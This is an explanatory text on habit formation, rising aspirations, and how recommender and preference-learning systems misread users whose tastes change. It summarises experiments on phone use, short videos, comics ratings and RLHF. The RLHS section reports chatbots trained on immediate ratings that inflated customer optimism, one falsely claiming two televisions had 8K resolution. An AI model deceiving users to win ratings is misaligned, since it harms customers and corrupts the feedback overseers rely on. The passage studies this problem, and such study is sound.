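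While the bonus was in effect, it reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, use stayed 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes, or about 8 per cent, lower over the three weeks after that. If people had no habits, use should have returned to normal immediately. This pattern fits a habit stock that had run down and was slowly building up again, though Allcott and colleagues note that learning or changes in people's online contacts could also produce it.

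The three-week notice tested whether people planned for the habit. Those who did would have cut back before the bonus began, since a weaker habit would make the paid reduction easier. The model predicted that fully forward-looking users would make an early cut of about 16 minutes a day. The actual cut, measured in the second half of the notice period, was about 2 minutes, or 12 per cent of the prediction. Yet participants forecast quite accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments stopped. They knew about the habit but took little account of it when deciding how much to use the apps.

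Smokers in Gruber and Kőszegi's study did respond to advance notice, so the two results may differ because cigarettes differ from phones. Still, people who know about a habit but ignore it in practice do not fit Becker and Murphy's account, in which people plan consistently and consider the later effects of each choice.

### Limits that people set for themselves

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes now to restrict their choices later. In the experiment, participants could set a daily time limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, some participants could extend it at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not extend it at all.

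Setting limits was optional, and the researchers did not pay people to do it. Even so, 89 per cent of the people with the tool at some point set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the final three weeks. The tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks.

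Someone who sets a 30-minute viewing limit on Monday expects to want more on Tuesday and does not want to act on that desire. A person who expected to agree with their later choices would have no reason to pay for such a limit, so these limits are evidence that people reject some of their own later wants. A viewing log would record only the desire to continue. A system that learns from behaviour would need to record the choice to set the limit too.

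Judging by past behaviour, the limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if everyone had kept to them, but people often wanted more time later and extended them. About half of the time saved on the six apps moved to other apps on the phone. At the start, 42 per cent said they used their phone the right amount, so not everyone wanted to change. These findings don't settle which of a person's conflicting wants should count. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised that question with an imagined case in which someone is given a drug that creates a craving, along with a reliable supply to satisfy it.

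To estimate the long-run effect of self-control problems on use, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model with a habit stock and a measure of temptation, the extra value that people place on use in the moment but not in advance. They assumed that the limits removed all of this temptation, which gave an immediate effect of 24 minutes a day. Lower use today also reduces demand tomorrow, which roughly doubled the effect to 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of use. The effect varied widely between participants. *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, attributes less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

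The 31 per cent figure depends more on the model than the other results do. The model assumes that demand follows a straight line and that the stock decays at a constant rate. It also predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as habits weaken, but in the experiment the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

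The 2026 brief adds several cautions. The experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, when people were using their phones more, although participants reported similar feelings about their phone use in 2019. Platforms have changed since then, especially with the growth of short videos. Participants chose to join and were not representative of American adults, but adjusting for their characteristics raised the estimate. The surveys guided people through setting limits, so offering the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect. The average age was 34 and nobody was under 18, so the results do not directly apply to children.

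Overuse does not mean that people would be better off without social media. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and it had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Since the study covered only a few weeks of lower use, it cannot show whether larger benefits would appear later.

The brief separates features that people enjoy and would choose in advance from features that they use in the moment but would rather not have. Both can increase the time people spend on a product, including an AI companion, so time alone doesn't show which kind a company has built. In March 2026, a California jury found in K.G.M. v. Meta that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury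 verdict*, 2026).

### Fitting the model to short videos

Platforms have far more data than any experiment, though they rarely record what users would have chosen in advance. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a version of the stock model to two sets of viewing records. One came from 10,000 volunteers and contained about a million interactions. The other covered 1,411 users of the Chinese platform Kuaishou. For each video, they estimated

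p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C measures time spent on the current video, and T is the stock from earlier videos in the session. The parameter a captures the initial benefit of watching, b captures how quickly that benefit diminishes, and w captures reinforcement. If w is positive, earlier viewing makes time on the current video more valuable.

The researchers found a positive w in both sets of records. Estimated utility rose, then fell as viewers tired, peaking on average at 6.7 minutes in the first set and 4.9 in the second. They found almost no such pattern in records from an online shop. People who rarely watched short videos had a w near zero, while moderately frequent viewers had the highest w.

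We can learn less about addiction from these results than the model's name suggests. The researchers could not observe utility, so for p they added the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video the person watched. This sum measures engagement, and part of the relationship is built in because the share watched rises with viewing time. The weights in the stock also fall by nine tenths from one video to the next, so a single video makes up most of the stock. A break of more than an hour starts a new session with an empty stock. The model can therefore describe momentum within a sitting, but not whether watching today increases demand tomorrow, which is what Allcott and colleagues measured.

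Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to imitate viewers and used it to simulate a platform that mixed more categories of video. The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. They recommend this variety to protect teenagers. But they trained the simulated viewers to score well on the same addiction model they used to judge the result, so the finding needs a test with real people. They also identify similar content as a main cause of fatigue and suggest that platforms could use the simulator to keep adults coming back without tiring them. If similar content does cause fatigue, a more varied feed might keep some people watching for longer.

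## Insatiability: why satisfied wants are replaced by new ones

Insatiability is the condition in which no attainable level of satisfaction ends the wanting. It is broader than habit, which makes people want more of something they already consume. Insatiability can arise even if each want disappears once satisfied, as long as another takes its place. For example, a family that longed for a third bedroom gets one, and a year later they long for a garden.

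People who call human wants insatiable may mean that everyone prefers more to less, that standards rise as people get more, or that producing goods creates the wants those goods satisfy. These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true even if the others are false.

### Preferring more to less

Economists often assume non-satiation, which means that if two baskets hold the same amount of one good and the first holds more of another, the consumer prefers the first, however full both already are. Autor (2016) subtitles this assumption "Never Get Enough" in *Axioms of Consumer Preference and the Theory of Choice*, a set of MIT lecture notes. He describes it as helpful but not necessary for building a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to the baskets a person prefers.

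In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) prove that prices can balance supply and demand in all markets at once. Their insatiability assumption is only that, for every basket of goods, there is another the consumer would prefer. They add that this need only hold for baskets the economy could actually provide. They also count the same good at two different times as two goods, so someone who doesn't want more cake tonight still fits the assumption if they would like a slice next week.

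Geoffrey Jehle explains in *Question about local non satiation* (2002) that a related axiom, local non-satiation, together with an assumption of continuity, puts the consumer's best affordable basket on the budget limit rather than inside it. This does not imply that people are dissatisfied. A woman who is delighted with her bookshelf still prefers more to less if she would accept one more novel as a gift. Her preferences can also stay the same for life, so the axiom does not explain why new wants replace old ones.

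### Standards that rise with attainment

A simple model of rising standards measures satisfaction s as the gap between what a person has, x, and their aspiration level, a. Each period, the aspiration level closes half the gap:

sₜ = xₜ − aₜ

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + ½sₜ

The rule has the same form as Frederick and Loewenstein's equation for the adaptation level. Suppose a designer earns 10 and aspires to 10, and then a new client raises her income to 12.

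| Period | Aspiration if income stays at 12 | Satisfaction | Income needed to keep satisfaction at 2 | Aspiration at that income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 11.75 | 0.25 | 15 | 13 |

The fixed gain fades just as the tenant's enjoyment of the sea view did. The designer has to earn 1 more every period to keep her satisfaction at 2, because her aspiration level rises by the same amount. In this model, lasting satisfaction depends on how fast income grows, not how high it is. If her income reaches 15 and then drops back to 12 in the fifth period, her aspiration level is 14 and her satisfaction is −2, although the same income gave her a satisfaction of 2 at the start.

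Each unit of satisfaction raises her aspiration level by half a unit. If the most she can ever earn is 20, her aspiration level can rise by at most 10 in total, so her total future satisfaction can't exceed 20, however she spreads out the raises. She could hold her satisfaction at 2 per period for nine periods, after which it would fade.

The conclusion changes if adaptation is only partial. Suppose the aspiration level moves towards a target that rises by just 60 per cent of any gain above the original 10. An income of 12 then leaves a permanent satisfaction of 0.8, and an income of 15 leaves 2. If the share is 90 per cent, she needs an income of 30 to keep satisfaction at 2, and if it is 100 per cent, no fixed income is enough. Whether someone is insatiable therefore depends on how completely their standards adapt, which researchers can try to measure, and on what they can attain. The evidence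 on life events suggests that the share varies a good deal between kinds of change.

Several economists have tried to measure how aspirations change. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, found that people aspire to higher incomes when their own income or the average income is higher, and that higher aspirations are associated with lower life satisfaction, other things being equal. This supports the direction of change in the model but does not show that aspirations catch up completely. Groot and Maassen van den Brink, in *Life-satisfaction and preference drift*, estimate adaptation to income from people's reported life satisfaction.

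Aspirations can also fall. *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, by Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, studied poor households that did not receive better housing when their neighbours did. At first they were keener to improve their homes than those neighbours were. Eight months later the difference had disappeared, and they had not invested more in their homes. The paper estimates that the extra aspiration decayed by 38 per cent a month, which would leave about 2 per cent after eight months. That figure measures how fast aspirations adjust, and a person can adjust quickly but incompletely. Faster adjustment makes the designer's satisfaction settle sooner, but the level it settles at depends on how completely her aspirations adjust.

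### Why dissatisfaction can help an agent learn

If rising standards make people unhappy, it is puzzling that they are so common. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an advantage by simulating agents that learn by trial and error. A designer, standing in for evolution, wants an agent to collect as much food as possible, but can give it a different reward to learn from:

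f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The researchers treated f as the agent's momentary happiness. The term r is the objective reward, such as 1 for reaching food. Q is the agent's current estimate of the total future reward from the action it took, so the middle term compares the result with the agent's expectations. The last term compares the result with an aspiration level ρ, which the designer sets. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of the three weights, along with different aspiration levels, and measured how much objective reward the agents collected.

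Most of the agents moved around a seven-by-seven grid with walls, one food square, and a few squares that poisoned or trapped them. In one version, an agent that found the food could stay there. In another, reaching the food sent the agent to a random square, so it had to learn the way to the food from anywhere in the grid. In a third, the food moved every 1,250 steps. The table gives the average objective reward of the best agent of each type.

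| Environment | Reward only | Expectations only | Comparison only | Expectations and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent restarts after each visit | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives a reward of −0.9, so the agent soon prefers squares it hasn't tried. An agent that learns only from objective reward gets 0 from every empty square and wanders at random until it finds the food. If the aspiration level is too low, such as −0.1, every empty square gives a small positive reward, and the agent will probably never find the food.

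When the food moves, the agent also has to give up on a place that used to be good. In a simplified world of four squares, the agent that learned only from objective reward came to value the food square at 100, because it expected a reward of 1 at every future step with only a slight discount. It stayed for a long time after the food had gone. The value was 5 for the agent that used comparison and about 1 for the agent that used expectations as well, so both left much sooner.

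High aspirations became harmful when food was scarce. In a 13-by-13 grid, the agent that used only comparison collected about 103 units, while the agent that also used expectations collected 130. In a simpler version of this grid, each visit to the food sent the agent back to the start, where it kept falling short of its aspiration level and so valued the starting squares less and less. It began to avoid the food, taking three steps to reach it from an adjacent square. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life improved its results.

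Dubey and colleagues gave agents ten slot machines with very similar payouts. Agents that made comparisons did no better than those that did not, and their subjective rewards were lower throughout. When the payouts drifted constantly, the agent that raised its aspiration level at every step collected the most objective reward on average, about 34,600 compared with 32,200 for the agent that made no comparisons, but its subjective reward kept falling.

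The simulations show that dissatisfaction can help a simple learner, but they do not show that good learning requires it. On ten slot machines with fixed and clearly different payouts, a standard algorithm that favours options it is uncertain about beat all the comparing agents. The agents' unhappiness is also partly a matter of definition, since subtracting a positive aspiration level from every reward lowers f whatever the agent does. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not clearly separate wanting from liking.

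### Happiness as surprise

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define happiness entirely by expectations. If V is the agent's estimate of its total future reward and γ is its discount factor, then

happiness = r + γV(after) − V(before)

Suppose an agent receives 1 at every step and γ is 0.9. It values its future at 10, so its happiness is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. If the reward unexpectedly rises to 2, its happiness is 2 + 9 − 10 = 1 before it revises its estimate. Once it knows the rise is permanent, it values its future at 20, and its happiness is 2 + 18 − 20 = 0 again. But it would still choose 2 over 1, and a return to the old reward would now make it unhappy, so it still wants the higher reward after the happiness from getting it has gone.

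Daswani and Leike prove that if an agent knows its world, its expected happiness is zero whatever it does. An agent can be happy only through luck or because it expected too little. Luck averages out, and learning corrects the low expectations. Daswani and Leike connect this result with the hedonic treadmill but concede that it does not explain why some people are generally happier than others.

The evidence for the definition is mixed. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone gambling experiment with over 18,000 participants. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, while a model that equated happiness with accumulated reward reached 0.59. The average gamble paid close to nothing, so the two models made similar predictions and the test could not distinguish between them.

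Blain and Rutledge (2020) tested the role of surprise more precisely in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Seventy-five people repeatedly chose which of two cars would win a race, and the prize for each car varied at random, independently of its chance of winning. People were happier after more surprising wins, but the size of the prize made no difference. This supports the role of surprise, but it doesn't fit a definition in which a larger unexpected reward brings more happiness. A higher estimated chance of winning also raised happiness, apart from any surprise, so people who expected to win often, and did, could stay happier than average. The prizes were points in a short game, and money needed for rent may affect happiness more.

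### Does production create the wants it serves?

The standards discussed so far rise because of what a person receives or expects, but in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production itself creates wants. In his account, people come to want what they see their neighbours have, and companies advertise to create desire for what they make. He wrote that "expectation rises with attainment", and concluded that a richer society may be no better off, because the new goods only meet wants that their production created.

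In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the demons come from nowhere, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he raised the demons himself, and satisfying the passions they create makes them work harder, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith objected to justifying production by the urgency of wants that production had created. He accepted that a society could have good reason to satisfy bizarre or frivolous wants, although, according to Econlib, many readers mistook the book for an attack on showy spending.

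Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961 in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the innate ones were little more than food, shelter and sex. But he denied that learned wants are unimportant. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before she wrote them, and schools teach children to enjoy literature. Hayek argued that literature would be worthless by Galbraith's reasoning.

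Hayek also distinguished influencing wants from determining them. Each company tries to make people want its product, but its rivals do the same, and people also learn from one another. Together, companies shape the surroundings in which tastes form, but consumers still choose among their offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

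The example of literature shows that a want can matter even if production created it, but it does not refute Galbraith's narrower point that people can satisfy more wants without being better off. Suppose a reader who is happy with her books discovers an Austen novel. She now enjoys something extra and likes her other books as much as before. Now suppose a neighbour's new car makes a man ashamed of his own, and he buys a similar one to feel as he did before. In the model, the novel raises what the reader has, while the neighbour's car raises the man's aspiration level and his purchase then closes the gap. Neither Galbraith nor Hayek showed how common each kind of case is. Because both kinds add a sale, finding out would require measuring people's satisfaction before the new want appeared as well as after the purchase.

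Hayek argued that no producer can determine what people want, because sellers compete and people are also influenced by the example of others. His argument is weaker where one company controls most of what a person sees and can adjust it in response to their reactions.

### Satisfying each want without satisfying the person

A system that learns from comparisons cannot detect a rising aspiration level, just as it would miss the smoker's falling well-being. Suppose the designer chooses between incomes of 12 and 13. If her aspiration level is a, her satisfaction is 12 − a with the first and 13 − a with the second. The difference is always 1, so she is as likely to pick the higher income on the day of her first raise as years later, when each raise only keeps her from feeling worse off. The system could predict her choices as well as the formula allows, and supply what she prefers each time,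 while her satisfaction stayed the same.

Ratings depend on both the person's aspiration level and the quality of what the system provided, and the system cannot separate the two. The designer rates an income of 12 at 2 in the first period and at −2 in the fifth. The economist Christoph Wunder warns that when people's standards change, their judgments from different times are not comparable. A steady rating is just as ambiguous, because it may come from someone who is content with a fixed supply or from someone who needs a larger one every period to feel the same.

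To tell these people apart, a system would need to measure the standard separately. Stutzer used people's own evaluations of income for this purpose, and a system could periodically ask people how much would be enough. If the designer answers 10 in the first period and 13 in the fourth, after her income has risen from 12 to 15, she is no further above her standard than she was at the start.

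## What a learner that assumes fixed preferences gets wrong

A system can serve people badly when their preferences change, even if it has no motive to influence them. For example, a puzzle app might observe only what its users choose and try to give them what they enjoy. Like the standard methods, it treats each user's tastes as fixed.

### The snapshot error

Suppose a user does a puzzle every morning. Word searches start with an appeal of 8 for her and lose 0.2 each time she does one. Cryptic crosswords start at 6, because the clues baffle her, and gain 0.1 each time as she learns to solve them. On the first morning the appeals differ by 2, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88 per cent chance that she picks the word search.

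The app concludes that she prefers word searches and sends her one every morning. The table compares this with sending her only crosswords.

| Morning | Appeal of word search | Appeal of crossword | Word search total so far | Crossword total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| 15 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 99 | 100.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 122 | 139 |

The snapshot error is treating a preference measured at one moment as a guide to a whole period. The measurement was accurate, since she did prefer the word search that morning. If the app asked a million similar users on their first morning, it would only estimate the difference of 2 more precisely. How much the error matters depends on how long she uses the app. Over 14 mornings or fewer, word searches give the higher total.

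Asking again every morning recovers most of the loss. The app would then send word searches for ten mornings, until the two puzzles were level at 6, and crosswords after that, for a total of 135.5. This is still less than 139 because the app, like the greedy policy for songs, ignores how each morning's choice affects later mornings.

### Three explanations for one record

Now suppose that many users like her do both puzzles every morning and choose which to do first. The share who start with the word search falls from 88 per cent on the first morning to 2 per cent on the twentieth. As with the man who stopped ordering green curry, at least three accounts fit this record:

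- **Changed taste.** The appeal of word searches fell from 8 to 4.2 and that of crosswords rose from 6 to 7.9, and both changes will last.
- **Satiation.** Crosswords stayed at 6 throughout, while word searches dropped from 8 to 2.3 and will recover after a rest.
- **Learning.** The users' enjoyment never changed. They always enjoyed word searches at 4.2 and crosswords at 7.9, but they began by expecting 8 and 6.

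In all three accounts, the difference on morning n is 2 − 0.3(n − 1), so the formula gives each choice the same probability under all three. Even an unlimited number of such choices could not favour one account over another, which is called an identification problem. As with the skipped song, the right response depends on the explanation. The app should bring word searches back in a month if the users are satiated, but not if they never much enjoyed them.

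Two further kinds of evidence would separate the accounts:

| Evidence | Changed taste | Satiation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice after a month without puzzles | Crossword | Word search | Crossword |
| Repeated ratings of word searches, given just after finishing one | Fall and stay low | Fall, then recover after the break | Low from the start |

Something outside the app, such as the start of the school holidays, could also have changed what the users want. To test for this, the app could give randomly chosen groups the puzzles in different orders. The holidays would affect all the groups alike, so a difference between them would have to come from the puzzles.

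Repeated choices alone don't settle the question in real data either. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

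The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. In three of four tests, the error for the unstable group grew with the number of choices since training, which constant random noise would not explain.

About half of the participants belonged to groups that relied on fewer patient characteristics in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would be a reason to discount their later answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to prefer those answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

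Changed answers are also weak evidence of changed preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of cases. Ignoring ties, someone with fixed preferences who picks their favourite 80 per cent of the time would also agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

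### The same comics in two orders

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that an item's average rating stays fixed. The four researchers who had proposed the rebounding bandit to replace that assumption also worked on this study. American workers recruited on the online job platform Mechanical Turk each read 50 comics in less than half an hour and rated every one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a family comic, an office comic, a gag comic, and conservative and liberal political cartoons.

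Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks. Most of them either chose the next genre themselves or had a bandit algorithm choose it. The test of fixed preferences used the other 78, who were randomly assigned to one of two preset sequences. Forty people cycled through the genres, and 38 read all ten comics of one genre before moving to the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, in the same order within each genre. If preferences were fixed, each genre should have had about the same average rating in both groups.

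The table shows how much higher the average rating was when the genres alternated. A negative number means that people preferred the blocks.

| Genre | All 78 people | Daily comic readers (33) | Less frequent readers (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Conservative political | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Liberal political | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

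Across all participants, the difference was statistically significant for the family comic and both kinds of political cartoon, but not for the gag and office comics. The average differences for those two genres were near zero because daily readers rated every genre higher in blocks, while less frequent readers rated every genre higher when the genres alternated. A system fitted to one average reader would have treated order as irrelevant for office comics.

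The subgroups are small, and the reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers resampled individual ratings rather than whole people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few people read 50 comics in a sitting, so general boredom may have played a part. In the block sequence, it would mostly have affected the genres that came last. The experiment gives good evidence that ratings depend on order, but it doesn't identify the cause.

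The design can also miss some changes. If each word search makes the next one 0.2 less appealing, however long the gap between them, ten word searches average 7.1 in either sequence. So equal averages for a genre would not have shown that people's enjoyment of it was fixed.

### Experience that hides a taste

In the learning account, people find out what they enjoy by trying it. How well this works depends on what they try together, according to a mathematical model by Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*. In the model, a person's tastes are fixed but unknown to them. After each experience, the person revises their estimate of what every good is worth:

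new estimate = old estimate + ω × (actual enjoyment − expected enjoyment)

The weight ω differs between goods and depends on which goods the person has had together before.

Suppose a gym class is worth 4 to a student and a swim is worth 6. She has tried each once, on a good day for the class and a bad day for the swim, so she thinks both are worth 5. The leisure centre then sells her a session that combines the two. She expects 10 and, on average, gets 10. Her two mistakes cancel out, so nothing prompts her to correct either, however often she goes. If she tried the two separately, she would find that, on average, the class was worth 1 less than she expected and the swim 1 more.

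A different combination can make a mistake worse. If the session includes a swim twice as long, she expects 15 and gets 16. She credits both activities with part of the extra 1, so her estimate for the class rises from 5 to about 5.2, further from the true value of 4.

A person's estimate of how much they enjoy something can also change when they haven't tried it recently. Della Lena and colleagues give an example in which a person has had four goods in overlapping pairs: the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. The person then tries the first good alone and enjoys it 1 unit more than expected. The estimate for the first good rises by 0.38, but the estimate for the second falls by 0.15. If the first good is better than the person thought, the second probably contributed less to their enjoyment when they had both. Someone watching the person's choices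 could easily mistake this for a change of taste.

People learn fastest when they try each good alone and equally often. With n goods, the total expected squared error after t experiences is then σ²n²/t, where σ² is the variance of the random ups and downs in enjoyment. Twice as many goods therefore require four times as many experiences to reach the same total error. A provider that knows nothing about a person's tastes can slow the person's learning most by repeating the combinations they have already had most often, which is roughly what a recommender does when it favours popular items.

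The model is theoretical and assumes that people weigh their past experiences as well as a statistician would, though real people probably learn less efficiently. Its main lesson for preference learning is that a long, consistent record of choices can be based on a mistake that the person has never had the chance to discover.

### The state of the rater

The paid raters who compare chatbot answers can change too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) extends the Bradley–Terry formula by letting an answer's reward depend on the rater's state s, so that r(A) becomes r(A, s). A reward model trained on the raters' labels learns an average over the states they were in. If tiredness or distress pushes some raters towards A and others towards B, the effects largely cancel over many labels, but they don't cancel if most raters shift in the same direction.

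Suppose that raters under strain produce a fifth of the labels. When two answers are equally good, strain makes these raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more soothing one. The soothing answer then wins 53 per cent of all such comparisons instead of 50, and the reward model scores it 0.12 higher. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions does not remove this gap.

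Training a chatbot on the reward model can enlarge the effect. If training reaches its optimum, a reward advantage of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 makes the odds about 3.3 times as high.

The size of any such effect in real training data is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis, with illustrative numbers and a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers.

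Researchers have also seen people's labelling change during other tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a worker who labelled images almost perfectly for about 120 of 200 trials and then became much less accurate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts over several batches, and two gave increasingly long runs of the same label, a possible sign of fatigue. A similar decline is harder to notice when people label preferences because, unlike an image label, a preference has no correct answer to check against.

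### Asking again later

One proposed fix is to ask people to judge a result after they have lived with it. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when a related email appears, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

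Trust ratings changed for 40 of the 71 conversations, and 32 of those ratings fell. The average fall was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. A trial of AI companions also found that early ratings overstate later approval. In the browser study, one participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

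The study had only eight participants, so its evidence is weak. Of the five qualities the researchers compared, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and it narrowly met the threshold. Gebreegziabher and colleagues could not tell whether people were judging better the second time, had changed their expectations, or were showing hindsight bias. Answering the surveys may also have changed participants' judgments, since one said the repeated surveys had made her more critical of chatbots' flattery.

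In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on ratings given with simulated hindsight. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen next. The rater sees this simulated outcome before rating the advice.

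The main test was a simulated shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three products had it. The true benefit to the customer was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. A large language model played the customers and raters during training. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

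The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
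| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings are a poor guide here, since customers were about equally pleased with both chatbots before they learned the outcome (first row). The large differences in the other rows are strong evidence that hindsight training can correct false forecasts, at least in a task where one fact decides whether a purchase was good. However, the researchers assigned participants their requirements, so participants' own tastes weren't involved and nothing in the experiment could change the requirements.

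A later rating can still reflect only one moment. On the tenth morning of each puzzle type, the puzzle app's user would rate crosswords at 6.9 and word searches at 6.2, but the ratings over all ten mornings would total 71 for word searches and only 64.5 for crosswords. To compare the two periods, the app would need ratings from throughout each of them.

When people are asked to look back over the whole period, their answers depend on memory. In the comics experiment, participants were correct about 90 per cent of the time when asked whether they had read a comic, but only 58 to 77 per cent of the time when asked whether they had rated one 5 or higher. Accuracy on the rating question varied with how the experiment had chosen their comics, and was lowest for people who read the genres in blocks.

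### When the system has shaped the later judgement

Even a person with a perfect memory may judge by tastes that the system helped to form. Suppose sudoku and kakuro, another number puzzle, each start with an appeal of 6 for a new user of the puzzle app. Each morning, the appeal of the puzzle the app sends rises by 0.1, while the other's stays the same. After 20 mornings of sudoku, its appeal has risen to 8, and there is an 88 per cent chance that she prefers it. If the app had sent kakuro instead, she would prefer kakuro just as strongly, so her hindsight judgement would support either decision.

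RLHS defines a person's benefit by a single, fixed set of preferences, so it does not address this problem. Its simulated outcomes stop a chatbot from gaining by making false promises, but they don't model how the person's tastes respond to what happens.

A later judgement can also be wrong when tastes have stayed the same. After a year of combined sessions, the student at the leisure centre would still say that the class and the swim were equally good. Separate sessions would correct her mistake, because how much she enjoys each activity is fixed. The sudoku player's tastes change with exposure, so there is no fixed value to discover. The app could randomly assign some users to sudoku and others to kakuro to measure how much of their approval comes from exposure, but each group would still favour the puzzle it had received.

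## How recommender systems and their users' tastes shape each other

The user of the puzzle app came to prefer whichever puzzle the app had sent her. If the app learns from her choices, it learns a preference it helped to create and uses that preference to decide what to send next. Recommender systems on video, music and social media platforms can repeat this loop many times a day.

### Once round the loop

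Suppose a new viewer of a video app has a taste of 0.2 for football and 0.4 for cookery, where 0 means indifference and 1 means enthusiasm. The viewer's rating of a video equals their taste for its subject. A football video has values of 1 for football and 0 for cookery. As in the exposure model of Curmei and colleagues, each video moves the viewer's tastes a tenth of the way towards its values, so watching football also reduces their taste for cookery.

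The app knows nothing about this viewer. Football is popular this month because of a tournament, so the app starts with football.

| Football videos watched | Taste for football | Taste for cookery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The gap between the viewer's taste and the football videos starts at 0.8 and shrinks by a tenth with each video. After ten videos it is 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.28, so the taste for football has risen to about 0.72. The viewer preferred cookery at the start but preferred football after two videos.

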